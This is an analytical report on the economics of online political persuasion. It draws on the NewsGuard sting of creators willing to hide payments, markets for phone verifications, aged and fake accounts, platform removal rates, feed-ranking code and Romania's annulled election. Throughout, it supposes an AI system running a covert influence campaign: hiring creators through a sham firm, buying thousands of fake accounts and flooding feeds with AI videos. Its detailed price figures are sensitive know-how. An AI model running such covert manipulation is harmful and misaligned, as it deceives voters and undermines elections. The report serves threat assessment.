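Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) describes an October 2026 test of whether political creators would work for a firm that didn't exist. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, invented a consultancy called R&H Strategies and offered 60 American political creators between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate. It matched the proposed campaign to each creator's politics and required the creators to hide the payment from their viewers.

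Twenty-one creators said they were interested and didn't object to hiding the payment. Five declined, two questioned the condition, and the other 32 presumably didn't reply. Creators with 50,000 to 150,000 followers were the most likely to be interested. NewsGuard then held 12 phone calls with interested creators or their representatives, and nine confirmed that they would post the video without disclosing the payment. Talent managers gave three of the nine confirmations, and one manager later denied that the conversations amounted to accepting an agreement.

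The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) gives 35% as the share of creators who agreed to the deal. That figure counts 21 of the 60 creators, but a NewsGuard passage quoted in Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) describes those 21 only as interested. Counting nine instead of 21 gives 15%.

The test shows that a firm with no history can get some creators to agree on the phone. Heather Overstreet, a conservative creator in Missouri, challenged the callers and later posted a recording of the call, but she objected to the hidden payment, not to the firm itself. Hiding the payment breaks TikTok's rules, and she thought it also broke her state's (see "Checks outside the payment system").

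The test can't show how many creators would have completed the deal, because NewsGuard never commissioned a video or paid anyone. Some might have looked up the firm before signing a contract, or become suspicious when the money arrived from an unfamiliar account. The callers were also human, and they offered ordinary political work. An AI would have to handle the same calls, perhaps with a more unusual message.

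In 2024, American prosecutors alleged that employees of Russian state media had paid nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee. They alleged that the company hired popular right-wing creators, who made pro-Russian content for a long time without finding out that a foreign government was paying for it. The Los Angeles Times recounts the case in *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments*. PolitiFact calculated that the six creators on the company's website had a combined audience of over 20 million, though many people probably followed more than one of them.

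The group that made the $1,500 offer in Illinois had registered its website two weeks earlier and gave no contact details. A creator with about a million followers took its money anyway, then deleted his post and apologised once the story came out.

Creators seem to check what they are asked to say more carefully than who is paying them. In 2021 an agency called Fazze offered to pay French and German creators to spread falsehoods about Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The New York Times' *Disinformation for Hire, a Shadow Industry, Is Quietly Booming* reports that Fazze claimed a London address where reporters found no sign of the company. Some creators posted screenshots of the offer, which exposed the scheme. An AI could probably hire creators through an unknown firm if its message sounded ordinary, but if it asked for something false or bizarre, they might publish the offer.

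### Whether creators change their followers' views

Creators could be worth more than advertising at the same price per view if people believe them more than ads. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested creators' influence in a field experiment during the 2024 US election. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to spend August to December following five creators they didn't already follow.

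Some participants got recommendations for progressive creators who mostly covered politics. Others got recommendations for progressive creators who mostly posted about subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally made a video about policy. A placebo group got recommendations for creators who didn't discuss politics, and a control group got no recommendations. To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed about the creators' videos. The main results come from those participants.

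Following either kind of progressive creator moved people's policy views about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the placebo group's. A shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile. Participants also became about 10 percentage points more likely to give to liberal causes over conservative ones. Those who followed the political creators were several points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris, but neither kind of creator made people more likely to vote.

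Chmel and colleagues consider these effects larger than those of typical campaign outreach, but part of the gap arose because the placebo group moved to the right. Some of the researchers also help run the programme that paid many of the creators, although those researchers had no access to the data. Evidence elsewhere is mixed. Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025) found no change in attitudes in a month-long experiment with college students.

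A single sponsored post would do far less than this. The quiz participants watched 11 to 15 more videos by each of their five creators than the control group did, or roughly 65 extra videos. At $4 per 1,000 views, 65 views would cost 26 cents. The researchers paid each participant about $113 on average for passing quizzes, more than 400 times as much, to make sure that person kept watching. If "several points" means four, they paid about $2,800 for each additional Harris voter, not counting the cost of making the videos. A campaign whose audience watched willingly would pay much less, but it couldn't assume that the same person would see 65 of its videos.

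The creators who rarely discussed politics were more persuasive per political video. They published about 23 political videos on average during the experiment, compared with about 148 for the mostly political creators, yet both groups changed participants' policy views by similar amounts. Participants also rated the less political creators as more informative and trustworthy. This makes such creators attractive to hire, but only for a few videos, because one who posted about politics every day would become a political creator.

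### When followers notice

Critics argue that paid endorsements erode the trust that makes creators persuasive. In the experiment, creators had the most influence on people who felt connected to them and trusted them, so losing that trust should make a paid post less effective. Chmel and colleagues cite Kim and York (2025), who tracked long-time commenters on certain Instagram creators' posts. These commenters engaged less when the creators suddenly began posting about the Israel–Hamas war, possibly without being paid to.

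Many people also dislike the practice. In a Rainey Center survey that Linzer and colleagues cite, 48% of respondents said campaigns shouldn't be allowed to pay creators even if the creators disclose it. Linzer and colleagues add that commenters now regularly accuse unpaid creators of taking money. Some creators refuse payment for this reason. Link Lauren, who advised Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign, told the Los Angeles Times that a viewer might think he really believed what he was saying.

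Disapproval in a survey doesn't prove that paid posts stop working, and nobody in the cases above measured how much persuasion fell after followers found out. Getting caught also matters less to the buyer, who can hire someone else, than to the creator, who may lose an audience that took years to build. But a campaign that hires hundreds of creators is easier to notice than one that hires five. Beatrice Gomberg and Kaitlyn Hennessy, two creators who supported one of Steyer's rivals, spotted his paid videos because so many accounts were posting similar messages. If doubling the budget doubles the number of such videos, viewers get more chances to recognise the pattern, and each video may persuade fewer people.

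## What accounts and paid staff cost

A new social media account costs a few cents, while sellers often ask hundreds of dollars for an established one. A doorstep conversation probably costs several dollars in wages. Language models can do a campaign's writing, translating and replying, so most of the work it still pays people to do requires someone to be physically present or legally responsible.

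### The price of a phone verification

Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, to confirm that the account is linked to a real phone. Some firms sell these confirmations in bulk to people who run fake accounts. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues collected a year of these firms' prices for *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). They also run the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which updates the prices daily.

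The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index covers 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions, according to its *Methodology*. The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and chose a few of the largest that publish their prices and stock. They weight each price by the number of verifications available at that price.

In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. These figures come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

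Prices also differ between platforms. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The gap was wider for American phone numbers, which cost about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X, The Jerusalem Post reported.

In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, though 15% of WhatsApp's $1.02 price is only about 15 cents. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign that wants to look local has to buy local numbers. The researchers think this demand drives prices up.

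A verification doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer also had to pay for failed attempts, the 21% success rate would raise the cost of each American account from $0.26 to about $1.24.

### Why an established account costs more

An aged account has at least some of the followers, posts and history that a newly verified account lacks. These make it look more trustworthy to readers and less suspicious to the platform, and buying one saves the buyer months of building a following.

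Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, about 600 times the average price of an American verification. The platform medians were $14 for Facebook, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. Over 70% of the accounts with visible creation dates were less than three and a half years old, so buyers seem to be paying more for an audience than for age.

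Asking prices probably overstate what buyers pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) examined one marketplace where sellers wanted a total of $366.7 million for 25,404 accounts, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price came to $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Many sales happen privately, so $1.16 million understates total sales, but the gap between the averages suggests that many of the expensive accounts never sell.

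An AI that wanted 10,000 established accounts would pay $1.57 million at the median asking price in Beluri and colleagues' data. That is more than a quarter of all the accounts they found on sale over five months, so buying that many would probably push up the price. Some of the followers might be fake, and real ones might leave when an account changed subject, for example from jokes to tax policy.

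### How much fake activity survives

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, regularly buys fake engagement to see how much of it platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers opened 28 accounts, published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms, and paid ten providers to make the posts look popular.

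The providers delivered about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views, along with some followers, from 30,011 fake accounts. The researchers reported paying €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. Their summary also gives €252 as the cost of a separate advertising test, so the exact cost of the engagement is uncertain, but it was clearly very cheap.

| Platform | Price of a new fake account | Fake accounts removed within five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
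|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | 84% |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | 70% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. They also give two figures for the share of fake accounts that X removed, about half in their summary and 82% in their detailed results. Only the 82% fits the average they report for all seven platforms.

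That average was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024, so platforms have become much better at removing fake accounts (see "Checks outside the payment system"). They are worse at removing the engagement those accounts produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all of the accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place.

A large political campaign might lose more than this. In the previous edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) thought their purchases had probably escaped detection because they made so few.

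Buying fake engagement also doesn't directly put a post in front of people. For €10, a buyer could get 156,000 fake views on X, or about 6 cents per 1,000, but the purchase only helps if it leads the platform to show the post to real people. The section "Whether feeds reward good content or a large budget" covers that possibility.

In the advertising test, the researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts and used them to run ads on five platforms, receiving 206,234 views for €130. That is about €0.63 per 1,000 views, far below the usual prices on social media, perhaps because they didn't need to reach anyone in particular. These accounts cost more than ordinary fake ones, but the researchers still considered them relatively cheap.

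### Ten thousand accounts without readers

Suppose an AI buys verifications for 10,000 accounts at $0.10 each, for a total of $1,000. If platforms remove half of the accounts every five weeks, replacing them costs $500 each time, or about $5,000 over a year. Even if platforms removed 82% of them, as X did in the test, replacements would cost $820 every five weeks. Few campaigns that can afford advertising would struggle to pay this.

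Losing an account to removal costs more than the price of a replacement, because the new account starts without followers. The accounts' value depends on how many real people see their posts. If each of the 10,000 accounts posts once a day and an average of two people see each post, the accounts together get 20,000 views a day. The same number of ad impressions would cost about $270 at Synter's median price of $13.51 per 1,000. If only one post in 20 gets a single view, the accounts together get 500 views a day, worth less than $7.

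The AI could double the number of accounts from 10,000 to 20,000 for another $1,000. But if nobody sees the first 10,000, people probably won't notice the new ones either, so the AI's reach is limited by attention rather than money.

Some operators find readers by replying to posts that are already popular. In an analysis included by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, describes a move from closed networks of fake accounts towards comments under posts by journalists and influencers. Cyabra studied 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and judged 22% of them fake. Such comments may well get more readers than a post from an account with no followers, but the analysis doesn't measure how many people read them or were persuaded by them.

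Operators don't appear to spend much on fake engagement. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments to some of the providers in the test. The busiest address it could trace received about $265,000 in roughly 26 months, or $10,200 a month. Providers can use several addresses, so this is the minimum that provider received, but it is far less than what is spent on political advertising.

### The jobs AI removes

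Before language models, an online influence campaign needed a large staff. The best-documented payroll is that of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media. According to the US indictment of February 2018, its monthly budget was more than 73 million roubles (over $1.25 million) by September 2016. The agency employed hundreds of people for its online work, including designers, data analysts and technical staff, and had assigned more than 80 to the project aimed at Americans.

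The budget also paid for work aimed at audiences in Russia and elsewhere, so the American campaign cost less than the full amount. Much of the budget went on jobs that AI can now do, such as writing posts, translating them and holding conversations in the comments. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which AI models wrote posts and made pictures and videos, and other software published them. Once set up, it ran without human help on every platform they tested. They estimate that €10 buys thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of videos.

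If an operation the size of the Internet Research Agency saved half of its monthly budget this way, it could spend that $625,000 on advertising instead. At Synter's median price, that would buy about 46 million impressions a month, which is still fewer than one for every five American adults. AI therefore makes persuasion cheaper mainly by freeing money for advertising.

The Internet Research Agency also needed people in the United States. According to the indictment, its employees posed as Americans and paid one person to build a cage on a truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform for a rally. The employees organised this remotely, as an AI would have to.

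### The jobs that still need a person

Canvassers go from door to door and talk to whoever answers. The wage cost of each conversation is simple to calculate:

wages per conversation = hourly pay / conversations per hour

In the table, the lowest pay is California's minimum wage for 2026. The other figures are assumptions.

| Case | Hourly pay | Conversations per hour | Wages per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
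| Low | $16.90 | 6 | $2.82 |
| Middle | $25.00 | 4 | $6.25 |
| High | $35.00 | 2 | $17.50 |

Supervisors, transport and training cost extra. If they raised the middle case by half, each conversation would cost about $9.40. The number of conversations per hour affects this cost as much as pay does, because canvassers spend much of their time walking between houses and knocking on doors that nobody opens.

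A campaign could spend the $6.25 in wages for one conversation on about 460 ad impressions at Synter's median price instead. Canvassing is worth the money only if a conversation persuades more people, on average, than those impressions would (see "Turning reach into changed minds").

Canvassing also takes a lot of people. One million conversations at four an hour would take 250,000 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work for 1,000 canvassers. An AI with the $6.25 million for their wages could still struggle to recruit, train and supervise them in time.

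Events are cheaper to arrange but reach fewer people. Paying 200 people $100 each to attend a rally would cost $20,000, not including the venue. Few people outside the rally would hear about it unless journalists covered it or videos of it spread online.

An AI has less need to hire people to appear on camera, because AI-generated presenters cost little (see "What paid creators cost"). A campaign would still need a real person if the message depended on who was speaking, as with a local doctor, or if someone had to answer reporters' questions in person.

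JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system treats an AI that hires people as a legal person. Besides money, the AI therefore needs a human or a company to be the legal party to any lease or employment contract, even one the AI negotiated.

One person can sign for a campaign of almost any size. If that person charges $5,000, the fee is 10% of a $50,000 budget but only 0.01% of a $50 million one. Failing to find a willing signatory could stop a campaign from starting, but once someone has signed, the fee barely affects how many people the campaign can reach.

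### AI agents as employers

RentAHuman, the site where AI agents supposedly hire people for errands, launched in February 2026 and has far more workers than tasks. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. On 20 February, its homepage claimed 12,049 tasks, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 live listings. The study concluded that the larger number was probably the total of all worker openings the site had ever offered. An Ars Technica reporter spent two days looking for work there and earned nothing, according to the headline of *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

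It isn't clear how many of the employers are AIs. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, the median pay was about $25, and about 32% of the 303 listings came through software connections instead of the website. People can use software connections too, so those listings may not all have come from AIs acting on their own.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found a smaller share. He collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and excluded those that offered no work, such as advertisements. Only 72 of the remaining 779 labelled the employer as an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. Users or the platforms had supplied the labels, and nobody had verified them. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled.

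Some listings asked for work that a persuasion campaign could use. YeckehZaare found that 123 of the 779 listings required workers to post something publicly, and 378 required them to do something in the physical world. He studied only the advertisements, so his figures don't show how many people did the work or were paid.

An AI employer also has to check work it can't see. Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of listings from employers labelled human. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. If the difference is real, hiring through an AI involves extra work for both sides, and workers may want more than $25 to accept it.

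Clients' AI agents have also posted job advertisements on Upwork, an established freelance marketplace, but with little success so far, according to its chief executive, Hayden Brown (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). Those agents were working for existing clients, so a human or company had already opened each account.

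## Whether feeds reward good content or a large budget

A recommendation feed is the stream of posts that an app picks for each user, such as TikTok's For You page. Publishing there is free, and a post can reach people who have never heard of its author. In 2026 Dash Social, which sells social media software, announced that brands now get more views from people who don't follow them than from people who do. An AI that could get enough organic reach, meaning the audience a post gets without payment, would hardly need a budget.

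### How a feed picks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed. X (2026) describes the main steps in notes that accompany the code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds the settings from the August 2026 release, which its writer read with the help of AI. When a user opens the app, X's software does roughly the following:

1. It gathers a few thousand posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. It finds the others by comparing the user's recent activity with posts from across the platform.
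2. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors.
3. A model predicts how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, share it, report it and so on, with about sixty predictions per post.
4. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.
5. It adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a post by a stranger keeps 75%.
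6. It shows the user 35 of the highest-scoring posts.

The calculation in step 4 is:

score = sum of (weight × predicted chance of the action)

The weights below are from August 2026, and the chances are invented.

| Action | Weight | Chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |

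The post scores about 0.042, or 0.031 if the user doesn't follow its author. A one in 10,000 chance of a report cancels more than a third of the positive score, so a message that annoys even a few people loses much of its score. X also changes the weights often. By December a like counted for 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the code by a user named Mick.

The author's follower count isn't part of the sum, so a stranger's post can rank above a celebrity's if the model predicts that people will respond to it. But the model has little data on a new post, so platforms test it on users. Tech Brew (2020) described how TikTok showed each new video to a small group of users, in between more popular videos. If the group responded well, TikTok showed the video to a larger group and repeated the test.

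X reserves a place in the feed to try out posts from smaller accounts. In the August code, one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, could move up to around fifteenth place in a user's feed. Mick reports that by December the follower limit had risen to 50,000, and that the trial ended after two hours or 200 views. The average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, so most people probably see about one trial post a day at most.

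TikTok (2023) says that neither an author's follower count nor earlier hits directly affect its recommendations, although accounts with more followers are still likely to get more views. It treats watching a longer video to the end as a strong sign of interest. Outsiders cannot verify this. They can check more of X's system, but X has withheld the parts that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

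Repeated testing gives a few posts most of the audience. Suppose a platform shows each new video to 1,000 people, and the audience grows tenfold each time the video passes a test. If one video in ten passes each test, 1,000 videos end up like this:

| Views per video | Videos | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 900,000 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 900,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

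Videos average 3,700 views, but nine in ten get only 1,000. One in 1,000 reaches a million people, and its author may have had no followers when posting it.

### Campaigns that won on content

Zohran Mamdani, a New York state legislator, was polling at about 1% in the race for mayor of New York City in early 2025. That June he beat Andrew Cuomo, a former governor, by 56% to 44% in the final round of the Democratic primary, and he won the general election in November. A group supporting Cuomo spent more than $20 million on the primary, while city rules limited Mamdani's own campaign to about $8 million. Mamdani became known largely through short videos, including one in which he asked street vendors why a plate of chicken and rice now cost $10.

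But Mamdani was not short of money. New York City matches small donations with public funds, and in March 2025 he asked supporters to stop donating because he was about to reach the spending limit. He also had tens of thousands of volunteers. His victory is good evidence that a campaign with $8 million and popular videos can beat one with far more money, but we can't infer from it how he would have done with $80,000. Many of the videos also worked because he was a candidate whom people could meet on the street and vote for, which an AI would not be.

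Data from the 2026 midterms cover many more creators. Digiday reports a count by Kyra, a firm that runs creator campaigns for brands.

| Lean of creators | Creators | Posts | Views | Views per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 146 | 923 | 329.9 million | about 357,000 |
| Republican | 27 | 170 | 37 million | about 218,000 |

Democratic-leaning creators got nearly nine times as many views as Republican-leaning ones, in an election that Democrats won despite spending less on advertising. They published more than five times as many posts, and their average post got about 1.6 times as many views. Both groups averaged just over six posts per creator, so most of the gap in views came from the larger number of Democratic-leaning creators.

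Kyra warned that its count leaves out X, podcasts, the video site Rumble and long YouTube videos, where many people think right-leaning creators do better. It also had little data on short YouTube videos. A fuller count could shrink the gap or reverse it. Mark Jablonowski of DSPolitical, an advertising technology firm that works mostly for Democrats, told Digiday that this was one of the first years in which Democrats had put significant resources into creators, so some of the extra posts may have been paid for. He also thought voters' anger about broken promises, war and inflation mattered far more than anyone's media strategy.

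### How much of success is luck

Once a post is popular, it looks better than the ones nobody saw. To find out how much of its success was luck, a researcher would have to release it again in an identical world. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something close to this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The others were divided at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any large difference between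 worlds had to come from chance and from people following each other.

In all eight worlds, popular songs became more popular than they did when people chose alone, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects grew stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that one song, ranked 26th for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

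Real feeds probably leave more to chance than these experiments did, because people choose among far more than 48 items and constantly see what others like. But a feed that tests each video on new audiences gives it several chances to catch on, whereas a song in the second experiment could sink to the bottom of the list after a few early visitors ignored it.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites. Fewer than 3% of the tweets got ten or more retweets. They trained a model on the first three weeks of tweets, tested it on the last week, and scored it by the share of the variation in retweets it explained.

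| What the model knew | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The content, including how the same link had done before | under 5% |
| Basic facts about the author, such as follower count | nearly 20% |
| Also the author's average retweets in the past | 42% |
| Everything, for the tweets with complete data | 48% |

More than half of the variation remained unexplained, and Martin and colleagues think much of that is due to chance, so a better model couldn't explain it. The figures are less conclusive about how much content matters. The model's inputs included a link's website and subject, but not whether the story was funny or moving. An author's past retweets also partly measure how good that author's posts usually are. In 2015, people on Twitter mostly saw posts by accounts they followed, so having followers mattered more than it does in a feed like TikTok's.

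If nobody can predict which posts will spread, a sponsor may do better by paying for many posts than by paying one famous person. Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, tracked 74 million occasions when links spread among 1.6 million Twitter users in 2009. Users with many followers and past successes started the largest chains of sharing, but even they usually failed to start a large one. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that ordinary users would often be better value than famous ones, though not at every price. Bruce Clay's *SES New York Keynote with Duncan Watts*, notes from a talk by one of the researchers, explains that the choice depends on how much it costs to recruit many ordinary users.

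Suppose a celebrity charges $10,000 for a post that gets 500,000 views, or $20 per 1,000 views, while 200 ordinary creators charge $50 each and get 750,000 views in total. If finding, briefing and paying each creator costs another $5, the total is $11,000, or about $14.70 per 1,000 views. If it costs another $50, the total is $20,000, or about $26.70 per 1,000 views. Ordinary creators are cheaper per view only if recruiting each one costs less than about $25. An AI agent that could write to 200 people and handle their questions for almost nothing would therefore have more reason than a human sponsor to hire ordinary creators.

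### What money buys in a feed

A boosted post is an ordinary post that its author pays the platform to show to more people. It costs about as much as other advertising, but the people who see it can share it or respond in ways that lead the feed to show it to others. Martin and colleagues modelled sharing with a reproduction number, *R*, borrowed from the study of epidemics. It is the average number of new people to whom each person who shares a post passes it on. Applied loosely to views, if every view leads to *R* more, then each paid view produces this many in total:

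1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*), as long as *R* is below 1

If each view of a post leads to an average of *R* more views, a dull post with an *R* of 0 gets only the views its author paid for. The total is twice as large at an *R* of 0.5, five times as large at 0.8, and twenty times as large at 0.95. If the paid views cost Synter's median price of $13.51 per 1,000, the price per 1,000 total views falls to $6.76, $2.70 and $0.68. A campaign with a good post therefore has more reason to spend money on it, because each paid view brings more views in total. If *R* is above 1, the post keeps spreading without more paid views until it runs out of interested people, and the budget hardly matters.

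Sponsors can also pay for clipping, in which many people cut short clips from a longer video, post them on their own accounts and receive a fee per 1,000 views. Clipping marketplaces have advertised rates of roughly $1 to $5, in line with the $4 that Frontier Media paid for political videos (see "What paid creators cost"). The sponsor doesn't always need the money upfront. In 2022 the *Observer* reported that members of Andrew Tate's paid online programme were flooding TikTok with clips of him because they earned commission when viewers signed up. TikTok videos carrying his name had reached 11.6 billion views. The new members' fees could cover the commission.

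Platform staff can also promote individual posts by hand. *Forbes* reported in 2023 that staff at TikTok and its parent company could "heat" chosen videos to reach a set number of views, and that heated videos accounted for about 1% to 2% of daily views. TikTok said it promoted some videos to add variety and to introduce celebrities and new creators. The same year, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Twitter engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000. Neither company offers this kind of help for sale. A large advertiser or a famous creator might get it through contacts at the platform, but an unknown AI-run account almost certainly wouldn't.

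Marketers often complain that organic reach keeps falling and that platforms reduce it to sell advertising. The agency Ogilvy found that posts on brands' Facebook pages reached about 12% of their followers in October 2013 and only 6% four months later. A page with 100,000 followers would have lost 6,000 readers per post, and reaching that many people again at Synter's median price would cost $81 each time. This decline matters less to a newcomer, who has no followers yet. Dash Social's figures suggest that feeds now show brands' posts to many people who don't follow them.

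Posting more often doesn't necessarily help. Brands in Dash Social's data that posted fewer than six times a week had 93% higher engagement. This may be because they published only their best posts, but X also ranks repeated posts by one author lower, which would have a similar effect.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with 2.1 million votes, or about 23%. Most polls had put him below 10%. He ran without a party, declared no campaign spending, and built his support mainly on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It found that social media manipulation and undeclared campaign funding had made the contest unfair.

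Two days before the ruling, the president had published reports from Romania's intelligence services. The services alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, including nearly 800 that dated from 2016 and had done little until then. They also alleged that one TikTok user had given $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu.

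At Synter's median price, $381,000 would buy about 28 million impressions, or roughly one and a half for each of Romania's 18 million registered voters. Advertising is cheaper in Romania than in the United States, but the alleged payments still look too small to have paid for all of his reach. If the allegations are true, the money probably helped start something that ordinary users and TikTok's feed then spread without payment.

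Georgescu reached an enormous audience on TikTok, and some creators took money for posts that ended up helping him. It is much less clear who paid them. More than 100 creators had posted videos describing an ideal president without naming anyone, and many comments named Georgescu. The Romanian news site *Snoop* later reported that tax investigators had traced the money for this campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was running its own candidate. The party said that somebody had hijacked its campaign.

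Romanian officials blamed Russia, which denied interfering. The published reports contained little evidence that outsiders could check. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

It is also unclear how many votes the promotion won. Romania barred Georgescu from standing when it reran the election in May 2025, but George Simion, a nationalist he supported, won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. So a large audience for Georgescu's message already existed. His message may have had a high *R* in the sharing formula in Romania at the time, and the same payments might have achieved very little for a candidate few people wanted.

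### What 10,000 videos cost

Suppose one video in 1,000 reaches a million views, and the smaller successes are the same as in the earlier example. A campaign that publishes 10,000 videos can expect ten such hits and 37 million views in total. If the videos succeed or fail independently, it will probably get between 4 and 16 hits, and its chance of getting none is about one in 22,000.

Making 10,000 videos would cost $300,000 at $30 each, the most that the progressive group in "What paid creators cost" paid ordinary people per post. That works out to $30,000 per hit and $8.11 per 1,000 views, which is cheaper than the median ad in Synter's sample. If the 10,000 videos were AI-generated, they would cost $20,000 at $2 each, the middle of an AI advertising founder's estimate. That works out to $2,000 per hit and 54 cents per 1,000 views. The campaign would also need 1,000 accounts if it posted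 ten videos on each, but phone verifications for those would cost only around $110 on TikTok.

The AI-made videos are 15 times cheaper only if they do as well as the human ones. Two large counts from 2025 suggest that AI videos can attract an audience. AI Forensics, a European research group, found 354 TikTok accounts that had published 43,000 AI-generated posts in about a month and received 4.5 billion views, or about 105,000 per post. Kapwing, which makes video software, looked at 15,000 of the world's most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that published only low-quality AI videos and had 63 billion views in total. When Kapwing opened a new YouTube account, about a fifth of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-generated.

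The researchers found these accounts partly because they were successful, so an ordinary AI video probably gets far fewer than 105,000 views. Much of the material was also entertainment, such as talking animals, and promoted no opinion. Graphika, a firm that investigates influence campaigns, found in 2025 that state-backed campaigns had widely adopted AI tools but mostly produced low-quality material that real users ignored. Some posts by the AI-generated presenters who supported Trump before the 2026 midterms did much better, but those are also the posts that people noticed, so they may not be typical.

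### Duplicate filters and rival AI videos

An AI that posts ten thousand videos gets ten thousand chances to reach viewers only if the platform treats the videos as different. TikTok says it doesn't recommend duplicated content or spam. In July 2025 Meta announced that if a Facebook account repeatedly reused other people's material, it would show all of that account's posts to fewer people. X's software reduces the number of similar posts in each user's feed. Mick reports that X has also built a filter that would show a user only one copy of an image posted by several accounts, but hasn't switched it on. He also found an "llm slop" label in X's code, which X applies to some AI-written replies.

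The odds also depend on how much everyone else publishes. Suppose 200 million people a day each see one trial post from a newcomer. If newcomers publish a million posts that day, each post gets an average of 200 trial views. If AI raises the number of posts to ten million, the average falls to 20, because people don't gain any extra time to watch. AI makes posts cheaper to produce for every campaign and every other account, so each attempt becomes less likely to succeed.

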